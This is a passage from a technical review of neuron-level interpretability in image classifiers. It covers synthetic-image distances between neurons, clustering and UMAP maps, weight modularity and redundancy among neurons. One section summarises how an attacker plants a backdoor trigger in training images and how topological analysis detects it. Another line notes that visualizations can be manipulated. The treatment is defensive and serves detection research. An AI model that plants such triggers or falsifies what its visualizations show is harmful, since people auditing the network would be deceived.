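Bykov and colleagues checked whether the synthetic distance reproduces the one from photographs. They calculated both distances for all pairs of ResNet18's 1,000 class outputs, using 50 images per output for each distance, and measured the typical gap between them (the root mean square error). The gap narrowed with more optimisation steps. For any number of steps, it was smallest when the photographs came from large blocks, which suggests that the synthetic distance tracks responses to the most strongly activating photographs.

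They conclude that the angles between neurons are largely preserved. But most pairs consist of unrelated classes, so a measure that put every pair about 0.71 apart might also have a small average error.

A second test is harder to pass by accident. Bykov and colleagues compared the synthetic distances with the same semantic distances, from WordNet and Word2Vec, that they had used to test the other measures. These are the correlations for the eight ImageNet classifiers:

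| Network | Synthetic EA, pairwise | Synthetic EA, layer-wise | Pearson | Real-image EA, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| ResNet18 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| AlexNet | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| BEiT | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
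| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Bykov and colleagues describe the synthetic distance as "on par" with measures that use data. On ImageNet, that is fair for the layer-wise version compared with Pearson or Spearman distance, but too generous compared with EA distance on real images. EA distance on real images did better on all eight ImageNet networks and all eight CIFAR-100 networks. On CIFAR-100, the synthetic distance averaged 0.36 (pairwise) and 0.40 (layer-wise), while the layer-wise distance on real images averaged 0.56.

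The synthetic distances used only 3 images per output, compared with 50 photographs for the real-image version. Having fewer images probably explains little of the difference, because extra images helped far less than extra optimisation steps when Bykov and colleagues varied the settings on ResNet18.

The synthetic distance still recovers a good part of the human categories without any photographs, so the generated images are not just noise to the network. How much it loses relative to real images depends on the network. In the layer-wise version, the drop is 0.02 for MobileNetV2 and 0.22 for InceptionV3. An auditor with an unfamiliar network and no photographs cannot tell how large the drop is.

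### Do networks process synthetic images normally?

Geirhos and colleagues raise a more basic objection: a network may process a synthetic image quite differently from a photograph, even when both produce a high score for the same class. They tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. They reasoned that two photographs of cats should activate many of the same neurons in the layers before the output, because both show paws and whiskers. If a synthetic image made for the "cat" output shows the features that the network detects in real cats, it should activate those neurons too.

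They picked ten classes at random and generated ten synthetic images for each. At each layer, they correlated the activations from a synthetic image with those from photographs of its class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between two of different classes.

Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored around 0, meaning that photographs of cats resembled synthetic cats about as little as they resembled photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. Similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since those layers process edges and colours, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that the middle layers, which detect parts of objects, should respond similarly to both kinds of image. They used Spearman correlation, which can miss rare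 responses, but Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave the same result.

Ordinary unfamiliarity isn't enough to explain why synthetic images do so badly. Geirhos and colleagues tested two other sets of photographs, one of ImageNet's classes but collected later, and one of objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within these sets still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled photographs in the main test. Synthetic images may be much stranger than any photograph, but that would also be a reason to doubt what they can show about photographs.

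The test is limited to one network and ten classes, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. InceptionV3, a later relative of the network they tested, was among those on which the synthetic distance lost the most, so Inception networks may be an unfavourable case. The correlation also covers every activation in a layer, so a synthetic cat could activate the whisker neurons normally and still score near 0 because the rest of the picture is odd.

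### Do the preserved angles answer the objection?

EA distance requires only that the two neurons respond to a synthetic image in roughly the same proportion as they would to a photograph, even if the image takes a different path through the network. The evidence from ResNet18 suggests that class outputs do this on average, and the agreement with human categories supports it. This partly answers whether neurons can be compared without the training images.

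But class outputs are in the last layer, where Geirhos and colleagues also found the most similarity. An auditor needs synthetic images least there, because each output has a class name that can be used to search for photographs. The Star Wars neuron is inside the network and has no name. Bykov and colleagues did not check angles in such layers. Geirhos and colleagues leave the question open too, because they generated images only for class outputs and then looked at how the middle layers responded. Images made for middle-layer neurons could give better or worse results.

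A distance computed from synthetic images could be wrong in at least two ways. Two neurons might both respond to a fine texture that is common in synthetic images and absent from photographs, so they would look close even though nothing in the real world activates both. Or two neurons might both respond to watermarks, while the image generated for each shows only the object that activates it most. They would then look unrelated, although a set of photographs containing watermarks could have revealed the link.

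Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a neuron's activation can be predicted from its extremes. Suppose someone knows which images activate a neuron $f$ most and least, along with the activations $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. If they guess the midpoint for every other image, they can never be wrong by more than $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neuron one can construct another that has the same two extremes and for which the rule's error is at least that large. This holds even if the neuron belongs to a neural network.

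The proof concerns the worst case, and real neurons may be much better behaved. Geirhos and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had seen synthetic images could tell, more often than chance, which of two photographs would strongly activate a neuron. But the choice was easy, because one photograph produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. The proof also applies only indirectly to EA distance, which measures how one neuron responds to the input that maximizes another. That response is a fact about the network, but inferring from it that the two neurons will respond alike to photographs requires further evidence.

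People who control a network can also deliberately change its visualizations while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged.

### Newer methods

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to make synthetic images look more like real ones. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that the standard methods still produce repetitive patterns on larger and more recent networks. They adjust the image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, rather than maximising a neuron's activation. For a class output, the references are photographs of that class, and for a neuron inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate it most.

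This method directly addresses the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found, since it makes synthetic images resemble photographs in the layers leading to the neuron. But it needs the images that DORA was designed to do without. With references from ImageNet, it would pull the Star Wars neuron's image towards the same misleading photographs. The alternative is to use a separate image generator to keep the result realistic, but Görgün and colleagues point out that it then becomes unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

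Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the choice between photographs and synthetic images as a trade-off. A limited dataset may contain only pictures that activate a feature weakly, while optimisation can produce strong responses to pictures unlike anything real. They look for the set of pictures that stays as close as possible to natural ones while reaching a chosen average activation. Its distribution is

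$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When $\beta$ is 0, these are ordinary pictures, and a higher $\beta$ gives more weight to those with high activations. To draw samples, Zhou and colleagues steer a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. They report good results on DINOv3, a recent vision model, though for features that a second network had extracted from its activations rather than for single neurons.

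The method still depends on data, because the formula makes $q(x)$ zero for any picture where $p(x)$ is zero, however strongly that picture would activate the neuron. A generator trained without anything like Star Wars could not reveal the Star Wars neuron. Generators trained on very large collections cover much more than ImageNet does, so the gap would be smaller, but it would still depend on which pictures someone chose to include.

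*Probing the Probes* offers modest support for the older method. Its synthetic images for six concepts, including "cat" and "pool table", were hard to interpret, but they showed exaggerated versions of the right features, consistent with the highest-scoring real images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other evidence such as real images.

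For the Star Wars neuron, that would mean collecting stills from the films and similar scenes from other science fiction, then comparing the activations. Real pictures are also needed to separate features that always occur together. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. The synthetic image for a neuron that responds only to grass might be a realistic picture of a cow in a field, which would pass their test. Photographs of empty fields and of cows indoors would show whether the neuron responds to the grass or the cow.

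## What groups do neurons form?

A functional distance compares neurons two at a time, so the output neurons for twenty dog breeds give 190 distances. To see larger patterns, researchers sort the neurons into clusters or draw a map on which similar neurons lie close together. Both methods lose information, and both can show groups even when the neurons don't naturally form any.

### From distances to clusters

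The simplest way to form clusters is to choose a cut-off, link every pair of neurons closer than that, and treat each connected set as a cluster. But polysemantic neurons can join unrelated neurons in one cluster. The mixed neuron in the earlier example was 0.16 from both the cat neuron and the car neuron by Extreme-Activation (EA) distance, while those two were 0.71 apart. A cut-off of 0.2 puts all three in one cluster, although the cat and car neurons have nothing in common. A stricter rule, which requires every pair in a cluster to be within the cut-off, separates the cat and car neurons, but it has to group the mixed neuron with only one of them, even though it belongs equally with both.

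Another approach needs no cut-off. It scores every possible grouping and searches for the best one. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) uses a score called modularity, which comes from the study of graphs (sets of points joined by links). Let $A_{ij}$ be the similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$, ignoring each neuron's similarity to itself. Let $k_i$ be the sum of neuron $i$'s similarities, and $2m$ the sum of all the $k_i$. In its standard form, the score is

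$$Q = \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} \left(\frac{A_{ij}}{2m} - \frac{k_i k_j}{(2m)^2}\right).$$

The first term sums to the share of all similarity that falls within groups. The second sums to the share expected if the links were random but each neuron kept the same total similarity.

Suppose four neurons form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between neurons from different pairs. The pairs contain 82% of the total similarity, compared with an expected 50%, so $Q$ is 0.32. If all the similarities were 0.5, the same two pairs would contain only 33%, and $Q$ would be −0.17. It would then be best to put all four neurons in one group, which always gives a $Q$ of 0.

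Modularity can therefore indicate that there are no groups, at least in a table this tidy. In a large table, chance variation alone usually gives some grouping a positive score, so the score means little without a baseline. *Clustering units in neural networks* also cautions that this kind of modularity differs from what engineers mean by a modular system. For example, twenty dog outputs may respond alike without forming a part of the network that does a separate job.

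### Maps of neurons

Bykov and colleagues draw maps with UMAP, a widely used program that turns a table of distances into positions on a plane. One map places ResNet18's 1,000 class outputs according to the layer-wise EA distance computed from synthetic images. Each point is coloured by the broad WordNet category of its class, and points of the same colour form visible clusters, although neither the distances nor the layout used WordNet. The clusters are unlikely to be an artefact of the layout, because distances of this kind, before any mapping, had a correlation of 0.47 with the semantic distances for ResNet18.

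Class outputs already have names, so this map is mainly a check that the method puts neurons with known meanings in sensible places. Bykov and colleagues also mapped the 2,048 unnamed neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP ResNet50, the layer that contains the Star Wars neuron. They picked out several distinct clusters by eye and then looked at the images that activate the neurons in them:

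| Cluster | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Asian geography | 14 |
| Reptiles | 14 |
| Explicit or pornographic images | 5 |
| Money and finance | 3 |
| Fish and aquariums | 2 |

Neurons that respond to India, China and Japan lie close together on the map. Other researchers had already reported geographical neurons in CLIP, but the map also shows that neurons for neighbouring countries respond similarly to each other's synthetic images. It doesn't show why. Pictures from the three countries may share buildings, scenery or writing, or CLIP's training captions may have described them in similar words.

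The clusters in the table contain 38 neurons, less than 2% of the layer. Bykov and colleagues chose them because they looked distinctive, and they don't report how many other clusters they inspected or how many of those made no sense. A fairer test would be to pick neighbouring neurons from random places on the map and ask people who don't know the layout whether the neurons' images have anything in common.

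### What UMAP preserves and distorts

UMAP places the points in three steps.

1. For each neuron, it finds the nearest neighbours in the table. The user chooses how many, and 15 is common.
2. It gives each link a strength between 0 and 1. If neuron $i$'s nearest neighbour is at distance $\rho_i$, the link from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ has strength

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d(i,j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

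where $\sigma_i$ is larger for neurons whose neighbours are more spread out. UMAP then combines the strengths in the two directions.

3. Starting from a rough layout, it repeatedly pulls linked neurons together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

UMAP links only nearest neighbours, so it mostly preserves which neurons are close together and does not use the exact distances between neurons that are far apart. If the dog cluster is nearer to the birds than to the vehicles on the map, that may reflect the starting layout or the random pushes rather than anything in the network.

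The second step also hides how tight a cluster is. A neuron's link to its nearest neighbour always has strength 1, whether the distance between them is 0.05 or 0.6. A loose cluster can therefore look as dense as a tight one, and a neuron far from all others can appear attached to a cluster. To find outlier neurons, it is better to search the table of distances and use the map only to display the result.

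Any flat map distorts some distances. Unrelated class outputs are all about 0.71 apart by pairwise EA distance, but at most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another. With four or more unrelated outputs, some pairs have to look closer than others.

Bykov and colleagues chose UMAP because it is fast and has few settings, and they cite studies in which it represented the structure of data accurately. UMAP tends to preserve local relations, such as the one they observed among India, China and Japan, but not distances like the one on the map between the country neurons and the reptile neurons.

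### Other kinds of similarity

Earlier visual tools grouped neurons by other kinds of similarity. CNNVis (2016) groups neurons that have similar average activations on each class. Summit (2019) counts how often each channel is among the most active for a class's images, and uses these counts to draw a map on which classes that activate the same channels are close together. NeuroCartography (2021) groups neurons whose top-activating image patches overlap. It also draws a map on which neurons are close together if they often respond strongly to the same images. Topographic activation maps (2022) arrange a layer's neurons on a plane so that neurons with similar activations are neighbours, then colour the plane to show the layer's response to a chosen set of inputs.

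These choices would affect what an auditor finds. A watermark that appears on a few pictures in each of many classes would hardly change the class averages that CNNVis compares, but it could dominate the top patches that NeuroCartography compares, for the same reason it produced a small EA distance in the earlier example.

### Groups in the weights

Neurons can also be grouped without any images. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. In their graph, each neuron is a point, and the strength of the link between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight connecting them. For a convolutional network, each channel is a point, and the strength of a link is the sum of the absolute values in the filter connecting two channels.

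They score a division into $k$ groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{g=1}^{k} \frac{W_g}{V_g}$$

Here $W_g$ is the total weight of the links that leave group $g$, and $V_g$ is the total weight of the links at each neuron, summed over the group. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's link weight that leads outside it, so a lower number means more separate groups. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups. There are too many possible groupings to try them all, so they used spectral clustering, an approximate method for finding a grouping with a low n-cut. It uses the graph's links to give each neuron a set of coordinates, with strongly connected neurons close together, and then clusters the coordinates.

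These groups differ from clusters of neurons that respond similarly. In simple networks, no weight connects two neurons in the same layer, so a well-separated group must span several layers.

Any uneven set of weights can produce some grouping by luck. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. The copies have the same architecture and the same weights, but not the arrangement that training produced. The comparison gave these results for six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with the n-cuts converted into average shares:

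| Network | Weight leading outside a group, trained | Weight leading outside a group, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Each network's groups were more separate than those of at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. In ResNet-18, about two thirds of a typical group's connection weight still leads outside the group. Inception-V3 appears to be the most modular, but its shuffled copies are almost as modular, so nearly all of its grouping comes from its architecture rather than from training.

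The results for smaller convolutional networks were mostly negative. Filan and colleagues trained 40 of them on pictures of digits or clothing, and tested each before and after pruning, which removes most of the weights. The network's groups were more separate than those in all 50 of its shuffled copies in only 13 of the 80 tests. Larger VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 passed 10 of 50 tests, and fully connected networks, which have no convolutional layers, passed 47 of 80. The ImageNet networks may differ because of their size, their data or how they were trained, but the study included only one copy of each, so we can't tell which of these is responsible.

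Filan and colleagues also studied where the groups come from. They trained fully connected networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were always the same, and in the other the network had to add two different digits and report the last digit of the sum. The second task allows a network to process each half separately and combine the results, and networks trained on it had more distinct groups relative to their shuffled copies. They found less support for the idea that different groups handle different kinds of picture. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines had no more distinct groups than networks trained on the lines alone.

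Groups can also appear when there is nothing meaningful to learn. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 pictures, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning their groups were no more separate than those of the shuffled copies. With 3,000 pictures, ten networks memorised every label, and the groups in each were more separate than those in any of its shuffled copies. The difference was about as large as in similar networks trained on real pictures. Groups in the weights are therefore evidence that a network has learned something, but it may only have memorised the label of each noisy picture. Since Filan and colleagues defined the groups without using activations, their results also don't show whether the neurons in a group respond to the same feature.

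### Components and loops

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, returned to correlations between activations, but compared neurons from different layers as well as within a layer. They wanted to detect backdoors, which are in effect spurious correlations created on purpose. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and changes their labels. The trained network then classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present.

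Zheng and colleagues set the distance between two neurons to one minus their Pearson correlation. Instead of choosing one cut-off for linking neurons, they raised the cut-off gradually and recorded two kinds of event:

- Connected components merge. At first every neuron is on its own, and each new link may join two separate clusters.
- Loops appear and later fill in. A loop is a closed chain of links with a hole in the middle. It fills in when further links divide the hole into triangles.

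For example, four neurons might respond to edges at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, with a correlation of 0.5 between neurons whose preferred angles differ by 45° and 0.1 between those that prefer perpendicular edges. The neurons form a ring because an edge at 180° is the same as one at 0°, so 135° is only 45° away from 0°. If distance is one minus correlation, the four neurons join into one component at a cut-off of 0.5, and a loop appears. At 0.9, links across the ring fill it in, so the loop lasts for 0.4. The loop shows that the neurons are arranged in a ring, whereas ordinary clustering would show only that they form a group of four.

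Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet18 networks on handwritten digits and calculated the correlations from a set of images that included the trigger. In the backdoored networks, components merged at lower cut-offs on average, which means neurons were more strongly correlated. The longest-lasting loop also lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 1% level.

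They then looked at the longest-lasting loops. In backdoored networks, these often contained a link between a neuron in an early layer and one in a late layer, which was rare in clean networks. They explain this link as a shortcut, in which an early neuron detects the trigger and neurons near the output depend heavily on it. This is plausible for a small, simple pattern that decides the label by itself. The links were longer on average across the 70 backdoored networks, but the supplementary analysis found clear long shortcuts in only about 10 of them. The explanation may therefore be right for some networks, but it doesn't account for most of them individually.

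The comparison was also easier than a real audit because the images contained the trigger. Adding a shared feature to the images raises the correlation between all the neurons that respond to it, as the watermark example showed. An auditor would usually have only clean images, so Zheng and colleagues took a few of these and changed them one pixel or small patch at a time to produce enough variation. They summarised each network's components and loops with 12 numbers and trained a classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones.

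The detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. The AUC was between 0.89 and 0.97 for four sets of networks trained on digits or CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 it was 0.97, compared with 0.81 for a classifier that used the correlation table directly. The components and loops therefore made useful information easier to extract. On networks from a public competition, the AUC was 0.87 for ResNets but only 0.69 for DenseNets.

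Like Cardozo and colleagues' classifier, this detector learned from many labelled networks with the same kind of defect, and in the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments every trigger had the same shape. An auditor with one network and no labelled examples could still calculate its components and loops, but would have little idea which values were normal.

### How far do relations fix what a neuron responds to?

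The correlations in the ring of edge neurons show which neurons have similar preferences, but not which neuron prefers 0°. The table of correlations would be the same if every neuron's preferred angle were 45° higher, or if the angles ran round the ring in the opposite direction. Of the 24 ways to assign the four angles to the four neurons, eight (four rotations, each with or without a reflection) fit the table equally well. More data would not help choose between them, because all eight predict the same correlations.

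In *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, Lässig (2026) examined this problem in living neurons from the visual cortex of mice. The main dataset contains recordings of 12,894 neurons from one mouse that watched films, and the recordings show a clear preferred orientation for 5,287 of them. Lässig divided the neurons into two halves. On the first half, he trained a decoder, a program that predicts each neuron's preferred orientation from a table of correlations among 512 neurons, without any information about the films. He then tested it on tables from the other half.

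The decoder's average error was 25°. Random guessing would give 45°, and always guessing the single best angle would give 41°. A simple method that used each neuron's own responses to the film, which the table of correlations leaves out, had an error of 20°. The decoder's error differed greatly between angles. It correctly classified a neuron's preference as closer to horizontal or vertical 79% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. For neurons that preferred diagonal edges, it did little better than chance.

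To explain how the decoder could identify absolute angles, Lässig sorted the neurons into eight orientation classes and averaged the correlations between classes. The table was close to circulant. In a circulant table, each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the correlation between two classes depends only on how many steps apart they are. Eight classes can be labelled in 40,320 ways, and a circulant table narrows these down to groups of 16 labellings that can't be told apart from the correlations. Each group consists of eight rotations, with or without a reflection.

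Lässig tested this by comparing tables from two separate sets of neurons under every possible relabelling. With the original tables, the correct labelling gave the best match. When he kept only the circulant part of each table, just 11% of classes got the right label, which is about chance, but the best match was always correct up to a rotation or reflection. The circulant part therefore preserved the order of the classes around the circle, while their absolute angles depended on small departures from symmetry.

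The most likely departure from uniformity across angles is that some neurons are more strongly correlated with one another than the rest are. In the primary visual cortex, which supplied most of the labelled neurons, those that preferred angles near 90° had the strongest average correlation, 1.77 times the average within the other classes. When Lässig simulated neurons without this difference, a decoder trained on them recovered the order of the angles but not their absolute values. When he added a stronger correlation around one angle, the decoder recovered the absolute values in all 15 runs. Adding more neurons that preferred horizontal or vertical edges, or making those neurons more selective, rarely worked.

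The simulation shows that uneven correlation is enough to fix the angles, but not that the decoder used it in the real recordings. Lässig tried to remove the difference from the mouse data, but the method revealed the correct classes, so the test was invalid.

Correlations alone also don't show which angle each class of neurons prefers. They can show that one class is more tightly correlated than the others, but the decoder had to learn from labelled neurons that this class prefers 90°. Such a rule may carry over to other brains, though only weakly. In a second dataset of 33 mice, correlations from films contained almost no information about orientation, so Lässig used the responses to moving stripes instead. When each table mixed neurons from several animals, a decoder tested on new mice had an error of roughly 35° to 38°. For tables from a single animal, its error was about 43°, hardly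 better than always guessing the best single angle.

Lässig had earlier posed the same question for artificial networks, and the argument from symmetry applies to them too, because it doesn't depend on what the neurons are made of. If CLIP's neurons for India, China and Japan were equally similar to one another and had the same relations to every other neuron, a table of distances could show that they belong together but not which country each responds to. In practice their relations to other neurons probably differ, which could distinguish them. Someone would still have to look at images that activate at least some of the neurons to learn that the cluster relates to countries.

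## How much do neurons in a layer duplicate one another?

If several neurons in a layer respond alike, the layer may be larger than it needs to be. Researchers call this kind of overlap redundancy, but they use the word for three different properties:

- Copying: two neurons have nearly the same activations on every picture, up to scale.
- Predictability: a weighted sum of other neurons in the layer reproduces a neuron's activations.
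- Removability: setting a neuron's activation to zero barely changes the network's output.

A neuron can be predictable from other neurons in its layer without being a copy of any of them. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cat, dog and car pictures. A cat neuron outputs 1 for cats and 0 otherwise, a dog neuron does the same for dogs, and a pet neuron outputs 1 for either animal and 0 for cars. The pet neuron's output is exactly the sum of the other two. But its Pearson correlation with each of them is only 0.5, and the cat and dog neurons have a correlation of −0.5, so a search for near-copies would find none.

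The three correlations do reveal the sum when taken together. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are a neuron's correlations with two others, and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between those two, the share of its variance that they predict is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}.$$

For the pet neuron, this is $(0.25+0.25+0.25)/0.75 = 1$. The individual correlations can be much weaker in larger sums. For example, a neuron that is the sum of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.1 with each. Ranking pairs by correlation therefore works well for finding copies but poorly for finding neurons that can be predicted from many others combined.

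Whether a neuron can be removed depends on the weights as well as the activations. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, prove by construction that a neuron can be predictable without being removable, or removable without being predictable. For example, a neuron with activation $u$ and a weight of 2 to the output contributes $2u$. If we add an exact copy and change the two weights to 101 and −99, the total is still $2u$, but deleting the copy leaves $101u$. Neither neuron can be removed without adjusting the other's weight. In the reverse case, the only neuron in a layer that responds to snow could have outgoing weights that are all zero. No other neuron would predict it, but deleting it would not change the output.

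### Wider layers

Casper and colleagues investigated why networks with far more neurons than they need don't become less accurate. They trained several architectures at different widths, including ResNet18 on ImageNet, two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, and small networks on artificial data. The widths mostly ranged from a quarter to four times the usual number of neurons per layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved as the networks widened.

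They measured removability by setting random groups of neurons to zero and estimating how many they could remove while at least 80% of the network's predictions stayed the same. They measured predictability with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of neurons that capture the most variance. If 200 such sums capture 95% of the variance in a layer of 512 neurons, the layer counts as having 312 redundant neurons.

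Each doubling of width more than doubled the numbers of removable and predictable neurons, except for predictable neurons in Inception-v3 and removable neurons in a ResNet56 trained on random labels. Casper and colleagues show that in untrained networks with random weights, both numbers should only double, so the extra growth comes from training. The number of remaining neurons also grew, but more slowly.

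The kind of redundancy that appeared depended on the random weights at the start of training. On CIFAR-10, wider networks developed more removable neurons if they started with smaller weights, and more correlated neurons if they started with larger ones. Both groups had the same architecture and task, and both stayed accurate, so neither kind of redundancy reveals much about the task. Redundancy also increased in networks that had memorised random labels, so it doesn't show that a network has learned anything general.

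### Averaging out noise

Duplicates can also improve a network. Suppose $k$ neurons all carry the same signal $s$, and each adds its own noise $e_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The network gives the same activations each time it sees a picture, so "noise" here means variation across pictures that has nothing to do with the signal. If the noise is independent between neurons, the variance of the noise in their average is

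$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Averaging 16 neurons that carry the same signal with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a sixteenth and its standard deviation to a quarter. Exact copies would share the same noise, so averaging them would not reduce it. If signal and noise have equal variance, two of the neurons with independent noise have a correlation of only 0.5, so a search for near-copies would miss them even though they carry the same signal.

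In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues looked for this kind of averaging in the layer just before the output. In wide networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they kept a random group of neurons in that layer and set the rest to zero without retraining. They tried 500 random groups of each size.

Small groups of neurons performed badly, but groups above a critical size still classified almost every training picture correctly. That size was about 50 of 512 neurons for digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10, and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. Above it, groups four times as large had about half as much excess error, measured relative to a combination of 20 of the widest networks. The standard deviation of averaged noise falls at the same rate.

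The match in rates is only suggestive, so Doimo and colleagues also tested the noise more directly. They predicted the whole layer's activations from weighted sums of each group's activations. Groups above the critical size predicted the layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. The low correlation matters because averaging doesn't remove shared noise. If the noise in every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1, averaging could never reduce its variance below a tenth of the original.

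In the CIFAR-10 network, a layer of 512 neurons contains about five groups of 100, each of which can perform the layer's function. The groups duplicate one another as wholes, but a neuron in one group doesn't necessarily have a counterpart in another.

These groups appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training pictures. Doimo and colleagues found no such groups in ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, even after widening the last hidden layer to 8,192 neurons. The widened network still misclassified about 8% of its training pictures, and 4,096 of the layer's neurons couldn't fully reconstruct the rest of the layer. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) still presents averaging as only a possible mechanism for the success of wide networks.

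Casper and colleagues found removable and predictable neurons in ImageNet networks, but they used a looser standard. A network can tolerate losing some neurons even when a random group of neurons from a layer cannot replace the whole layer.

### Random subsets

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, asked how many neurons a new task needs. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, and trained a new linear classifier on that subset. The table shows what share of the neurons they could discard and still reach 90% of the accuracy that the full layer gives:

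| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT-S/32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

All six networks need between about 100 and 205 neurons for CIFAR-10. The two vision transformers look less redundant than VGG16 mostly because their layers are smaller. Discarding 70% of a transformer layer's 384 neurons leaves 115, while discarding 95% of VGG16's 4,096 leaves 205. These figures are approximate, because Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes and five random subsets of each size. Both transformers are small by current standards.

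The results depend heavily on the task. ResNet50 can lose 90% of its neurons on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only 20% on Flowers, which has 102. The results also depend on the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with only eight neurons in the layer, it needed nearly all of them.

Nanda and colleagues found many dispensable neurons in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, while Doimo and colleagues found no interchangeable groups in such networks. The results may differ because Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset of neurons, allowed it to lose a tenth of its accuracy, and mostly used tasks with far fewer classes than ImageNet.

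A random subset can also work well when no two neurons in the layer are copies. If 100 neurons each respond to a different mixture of the same five features, almost any five of them are enough to recover all five features, although no two need be strongly correlated. Nanda and colleagues found that random subsets of more than about 20% of ResNet50's neurons worked about as well as the same number of principal components. This suggests that, as in the example, random neurons together cover the main directions of variation.

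When Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy. In a task with ten equally common classes, a fall from 100% to 90% accuracy could mean that accuracy fell slightly on every class, or that the network no longer recognised one of them at all. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether the discarded neurons were surplus.

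### The same neurons in different networks

A related question is whether separately trained networks develop the same neurons. If two networks start from different random weights and still develop the same neuron, chance is an unlikely explanation. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks modelled on AlexNet that differed only in their starting weights. Each correctly classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

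They then calculated the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another, using the activations at every location in the picture. They paired the neurons in two ways. The first matched each neuron with the one it correlated with most, so several neurons could share a partner. The second gave every neuron a different partner and maximised the total correlation.

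Even with partners shared, many neurons had no close match:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

When each neuron in one network had to be matched with a different neuron in the other, the poorer matches often became much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same feature. If one network has six neurons for faces and another has five, the sixth has to be matched with a neuron that is almost unrelated.

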